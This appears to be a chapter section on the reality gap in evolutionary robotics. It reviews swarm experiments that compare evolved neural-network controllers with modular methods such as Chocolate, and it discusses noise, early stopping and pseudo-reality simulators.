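Many studies that evolve controllers in simulation end with a test on a physical robot. This test can reveal an exploit but comes too late to prevent it. The experimenters saw the right-angle turner's collisions only after the search had finished. Testing controllers on hardware during the search could have lowered its score in the generation in which it first appeared.

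Testing only the final controllers takes much less time, though. Ten trials for each of ten controllers would take about 48 minutes on the Khepera, compared with 65 hours for one evolutionary run. If some controllers pass, the researcher can use one of those and discard the rest, but the test doesn't make the search any less likely to produce exploits. If every run exploits the same simulator error, no controller will pass, and the researcher will have to change the simulator or the method.

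Controllers evolved on hardware also need a final test outside the setup in which they evolved. Gongora and colleagues' helicopter would have held its altitude well in another trial on the stand. They discovered the problem only because they let it fly freely.

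## Restricting the controller: the robot swarm comparison

The sixth remedy, restricting the form a controller can take, needs no robot during the search. The main evidence for it comes from a swarm experiment in which Hasselmann and colleagues tested 500 automatically designed controllers on physical robots. The largest study in the earlier table tested 66 controllers.

### The 2021 experiment

The researchers mainly wanted to know which way of evolving neural networks works best for swarms. They compared nine methods built on four algorithms. EvoStick, the simplest, keeps the best 20 of 100 networks and replaces the rest with randomly altered copies of those 20. CMA-ES and xNES describe the population by a probability distribution and shift it toward networks that score well. The researchers ran each with a small network and with a larger one. They also tested four versions of NEAT, which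 also changes the connections within a network.

Each network took 24 sensor inputs plus a constant and set the speeds of the two wheels. The smallest networks had 50 adjustable weights, while those with an extra layer of 14 nodes had 353.

The swarm had five missions, which were to gather on one of two black areas, reach a single black area before time ran out, carry imaginary items from food sources to a nest, crowd into a shelter with walls on three sides, and pass through a gate in the right direction. Each method designed ten controllers per mission and could use up to 200,000 simulated trials for each controller.

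The researchers ran the robot trials in random order and discarded none of them. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and a program computed the scores. Nobody judged behavior by eye or picked out promising controllers, so this experiment avoids most of the problems with the earlier studies. If each controller ran once, the trials took about 22 hours, not counting preparation.

The experiment also included two baselines, Chocolate and the unoptimized random walk described earlier, called RandomWalk. The researchers regard a design method that cannot beat RandomWalk as a major failure. Chocolate was given the same simulator and the same number of simulated trials as the networks. It can combine up to four of its prepared behaviors, each with up to four ways of switching to another. A Chocolate controller for gathering might make a robot explore until it reaches black floor, stop there, and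 start exploring again with a small probability if few other robots are nearby.

In simulation, the networks did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better, and every method clearly beat RandomWalk. On the robots, all nine network methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than RandomWalk. The few differences between the network methods in simulation also disappeared on the robots, so choosing the one with the best simulated score would not have helped.

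Chocolate is a more informative comparison than RandomWalk, whose scores had little room to fall. Chocolate scored about as well as the networks in simulation, and its scores then fell much less.

In their later study of 1,021 swarm controllers, Ligot and Birattari give figures for the size of these losses. Their data include controllers from the 2021 experiment. They measure how wrong a simulated score is with

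$$\text{error} = \left(\frac{\hat{\theta}-\theta}{\theta}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the score in simulation and $\theta$ is the score on the robots. For evolved networks, the median error in the simulator used for design was almost 26. The square root of 26 is about 5.1, so the typical simulated score was about six times the real one. For controllers built from modules, including Chocolate's, the median error was 0.1, which means that simulation was off by about a third.

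### The noise that every method used

All the methods, including Chocolate, trained with random noise on the sensors and motors and with random starting positions. These precautions were evidently not enough, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they helped, because no method trained without noise. The networks might have done even worse without it, but not much worse, because they were already close to RandomWalk.

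Ligot and Birattari tested whether more noise would help. They used Chocolate and EvoStick to design controllers for two missions, gathering and foraging, first in the usual simulator and then in a noisier one. The noisier simulator had three times the wheel noise and 18 times the light-sensor noise, and a robot's chance of failing to locate a neighbor rose from 85% to 90%. They ran each method ten times per mission in each simulator, then tested each of the 80 resulting controllers once on a swarm of 20 e-pucks.

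| Method | Simulator used for design | Average share of simulated score lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | usual noise | 29% | 20% to 38% |
| Chocolate | more noise | 25% | 13% to 37% |
| EvoStick | usual noise | 81% | 74% to 88% |
| EvoStick | more noise | 86% | 80% to 92% |

The extra noise had no clear effect on either method and did not improve scores on the robots. The difference between the two methods is far too large to be due to chance.

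One reason may be that the simulator drew new noise for every wheel ten times a second. Over a three-minute trial, the average of a wheel's 1,800 draws is only about 1/42 as large as a typical single draw. A real robot can have an error that never averages out. In a press release from the Université libre de Bruxelles, Birattari gives the example of a robot that has to travel back and forth between two areas. Evolution might find a circular path that touches both, but if one wheel is slightly too large, the circle will have a different size and miss them.

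We can work out how sensitive such a path is. A two-wheeled robot with constant wheel speeds follows a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{v_r+v_l}{v_r-v_l}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the wheels and $v_r$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the right and left wheels. With wheels 5 cm apart and speeds of 10 and 9 cm/s, the radius is 47.5 cm. If the left wheel is 1% too large, its speed becomes 9.09 cm/s and the radius grows to 52.4 cm. A 1% error in the wheel therefore changes the circle by about 10%.

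Hasselmann and colleagues saw something similar to Birattari's illustrative example in their experiment. The simulated robots moved in orderly circles, while some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths. The researchers suspect the cause was small differences between individual robots, which the simulator treated as identical. Jakobi's maze simulator did include this sort of error, as a wheel-speed offset that stayed fixed throughout a trial. The swarm results are therefore evidence against relying on rapidly changing noise, but we can't judge from them how well minimal simulation would have worked.

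### Too much freedom or too many collisions?

The researchers attribute the networks' losses to overfitting, which they think Chocolate largely avoids because it has fewer options. RandomWalk's stability somewhat supports this. But it turns on the spot whenever it meets an obstacle, so it seldom keeps pushing against anything. Its success is good evidence that the simulator models free driving and obstacle detection correctly, but weak evidence about what happens when robots press against walls or each other.

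This is where Hasselmann and colleagues found that the simulator was wrong. Simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls, much as robots did in Habitat, while real robots got stuck and formed clusters. The discrepancy grew as more robots crowded into the same space.

Chocolate may have avoided this error mainly because of the behaviors it was given, rather than the number of controllers it can produce. These behaviors come from an earlier method called Vanilla, and all of them except stopping include a hand-written obstacle-avoidance routine. A search restricted to them can hardly produce a robot that depends on sliding along a wall. If they had included a behavior that pushed against walls, an equally restricted search might have exploited it.

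An earlier robot experiment gives some support to this alternative. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, compared EvoStick with Vanilla on five tasks, also with 20 e-pucks. Five swarm researchers supplied the tasks without knowing which behaviors Vanilla could use, so the tasks were not chosen to suit those behaviors.

| Task | Effect on the swarm | EvoStick's result on the robots |
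|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter | brings robots together | large drop, significantly worse than Vanilla |
| Gather on a black area | brings robots together | largest drop of any method, significantly worse than Vanilla |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | brings robots together | significantly worse than all other methods |
| Cover the largest area while staying connected | spreads robots out | better than Vanilla |
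| Cover the arena except for black areas | spreads robots out | about the same as the other methods |

EvoStick failed on the three tasks that bring robots together and did well enough on the two that spread them out, as we would expect if contact between robots caused most of the trouble. However, the tasks were classified (middle column) after the results were known, and with five tasks a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten. All five missions in the 2021 experiment drew robots toward the same places, so the networks might have lost less performance on missions that kept them apart.

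If freedom to fit the simulator is the problem, networks with 353 weights should transfer worse than networks with 50. In 2021, networks of all sizes did about equally badly. This counts somewhat against the idea that more freedom always means more overfitting, but the scores were so close to those of a random walk that any difference would be hard to detect.

Correcting the simulator's friction, evolving new networks and running them on the robots could separate the two explanations. Hasselmann and colleagues decline to make such corrections because a fix based on the failures of particular methods might not help with other missions or robots. They also want a design process that needs no human intervention once it starts. Those are sensible reasons not to adopt them as a general remedy, but the experiment would still be worth doing to find out what caused the losses.

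### Human designers and evolved parts

Chocolate differs from the networks in both its parts and its search algorithm, but the algorithm probably isn't what protects it. Vanilla uses the same parts as Chocolate with a simpler algorithm, and in 2014 it did significantly better than EvoStick over all five tasks combined.

Francesca and colleagues also had people design controllers in place of the algorithm. Each of the five researchers who had proposed the tasks wrote a program, in any way they liked, for a task proposed by one of the others. The next day, each assembled a controller by hand from Vanilla's parts for a different task. They had four hours for each controller and could test it only in the simulator. On the robots, the hand-assembled controllers did best overall, followed by Vanilla's. The freely written programs and EvoStick's networks came last.

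Surprisingly, experts who could write any program did worse than experts restricted to twelve prepared parts. The unrestricted programs also performed worse on the robots than in simulation. Presumably, a person who keeps adjusting a program until it works in a simulator can also come to depend on that simulator's errors.

The comparison between restricted and unrestricted programs is weaker than it looks. Every expert wrote the unrestricted program first, so they had an extra day's practice when they wrote the one restricted to the parts. Each group had only five programs, one per task, and ten robot trials of each program are little evidence of what other experts would have written. The significance test counted trials rather than programs, so it overstates how certain the difference is.

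None of this shows whether the parts have to be hand-written, but a method described in *AutoMoDe-Arlequin* (2020) could help answer that. Arlequin works like Chocolate, except that its behaviors are neural networks that EvoStick evolved in advance, without reference to the mission. Ligot and Birattari report that a group of six modular methods, including Arlequin, performed satisfactorily both in simulation and on robots. This suggests restriction can help even without hand-written behaviors. But most controllers in the group came from other methods, so the group's median error could be low even if Arlequin had a larger loss.

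### Stopping the search early

Another way to restrict a search is to stop it early. Engineers often do this when training neural networks, because after a certain point a network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, looked for the same pattern in robots.

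EvoStick ran 30 times on a task in which 20 e-puck robots had to gather on one of two black areas. The score was the share of the swarm on the more crowded area after four minutes. In each run, the best network was saved after 4, 16, 64 and 256 rounds of evolution, and each saved network was tested once in simulation and once on the robots.

Between rounds 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the robots, a pattern the researchers call overdesign. Both changes were statistically significant in a test that compared networks from the same run.

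In the swarm experiment, the last three quarters of the search made the real robots worse at the task. This is better evidence of growing exploitation of simulator errors than van Diggelen's walking experiment, in which successive tests could come from different runs. Weak motors could also widen the gap between simulated and real scores, but they would not normally make the real scores fall.

Given the 2016 result, the 2021 comparison's budget of 200,000 simulated trials may have been too large, at least for EvoStick on gathering tasks. EvoStick tests 100 networks ten times each per round, so this budget lasts 200 rounds. Hasselmann and colleagues considered it large enough because the networks did well in simulation, but a shorter search might have produced better robots. We don't know whether those robots would have come close to Chocolate's.

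To use early stopping, a researcher has to know when to stop. The 2016 experiment found the turning point only by running networks on the robots. The estimate was rough because the experiment tested nothing between rounds 64 and 256. It covered one method and one task, and Birattari and colleagues call the results preliminary. The best time to stop could easily differ between missions.

### A second simulator in place of the robot

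An easier way to find the turning point would be to test controllers in a second simulator that the search never uses. Ligot and Birattari call such a simulator a pseudo-reality in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*. They first used one to test whether controllers lose performance on robots because the real world is more complicated than any simulator.

Their pseudo-reality was the noisier simulator described above, which was the same program with different noise settings and so no more complex than the original. They adjusted those settings by trial and error until the simulator reproduced a result from earlier robot experiments, in which EvoStick beat Vanilla in simulation but lost to it on the robots. Because they tuned the simulator to produce this result, the match is not independent evidence that it resembles reality. The result does show that evolved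 networks can lose much of their score when only the amount of noise changes.

They then repeated the experiment with many simulators, drawing the noise settings at random from fixed ranges, and got similar results. These ranges were not centered on the original settings. Light-sensor noise, for example, was 0.05 in the original but could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 in the new simulators, so about 97% of them had noisier light sensors. The experiment therefore mostly tested how well controllers tolerate more noise, rather than change in general.

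The 1,021 controllers that had already run on robots were a fairer test, because most of them had not been used to choose the settings. For evolved networks, the noisier simulator reduced the median error from almost 26 down to 1, which means it typically overestimated their performance by a factor of about two instead of six. For modular controllers, both simulators were about equally accurate.

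Predicting which of two controllers would do better on the robots was much harder. Ligot and Birattari compared 43,520 pairs.

| Pairs compared | Original simulator correct | Noisier simulator correct |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 47% | 54% |
| Different kinds of design method | 51% | 67% |
| Same kind of design method | 45% | 46% |

The noisier simulator often correctly predicted that a modular controller would beat an evolved network, but it was no better than chance at predicting which of two networks would do better. This limits its use for early stopping, where the candidates are networks from the same run, although comparing a run's average scores over time might be easier than comparing individual networks.

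The test with 80 controllers checked whether the noisier simulator, which gave better predictions, was also more realistic and whether researchers should design controllers in it. EvoStick's networks lost just as much performance after evolving there. Ligot and Birattari take this as support for overfitting, since a search seems to exploit whichever simulator it uses. Inaccurate friction could also explain the result. The two simulators differ only in their noise settings, so they share the same friction errors, and networks that exploited them would fail on the robots regardless of which simulator they came from.

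### Comparisons since 2021

The same laboratory has continued to compare modular methods with evolved networks. Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms based on repertoires of behaviors*, compared Chocolate, Arlequin and EvoStick with Nata, another method that assembles evolved networks. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* (2024) compares a new modular method with a version of EvoStick adapted for e-pucks with extra equipment. The adapted EvoStick's networks have 427 weights.

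These studies extend the comparison to new missions and methods, but they are not independent replications because they use the same group's design methods and versions of the same small robot. In *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues ask whether controllers and design methods also carry over from one type of robot to another.

A 2025 review, *Towards applied swarm robotics*, describes modular design as promising but says it is uncertain whether findings from current research robots apply to the more advanced robots that real applications need. It recommends that researchers check simulated results on robots or, at a minimum, in a pseudo-reality. A pseudo-reality would be a poor substitute for robots when comparing two networks from the same method. None of these swarm experiments tested a transferability penalty, so they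 don't show whether restricting the controller works better than penalizing controllers that don't transfer.
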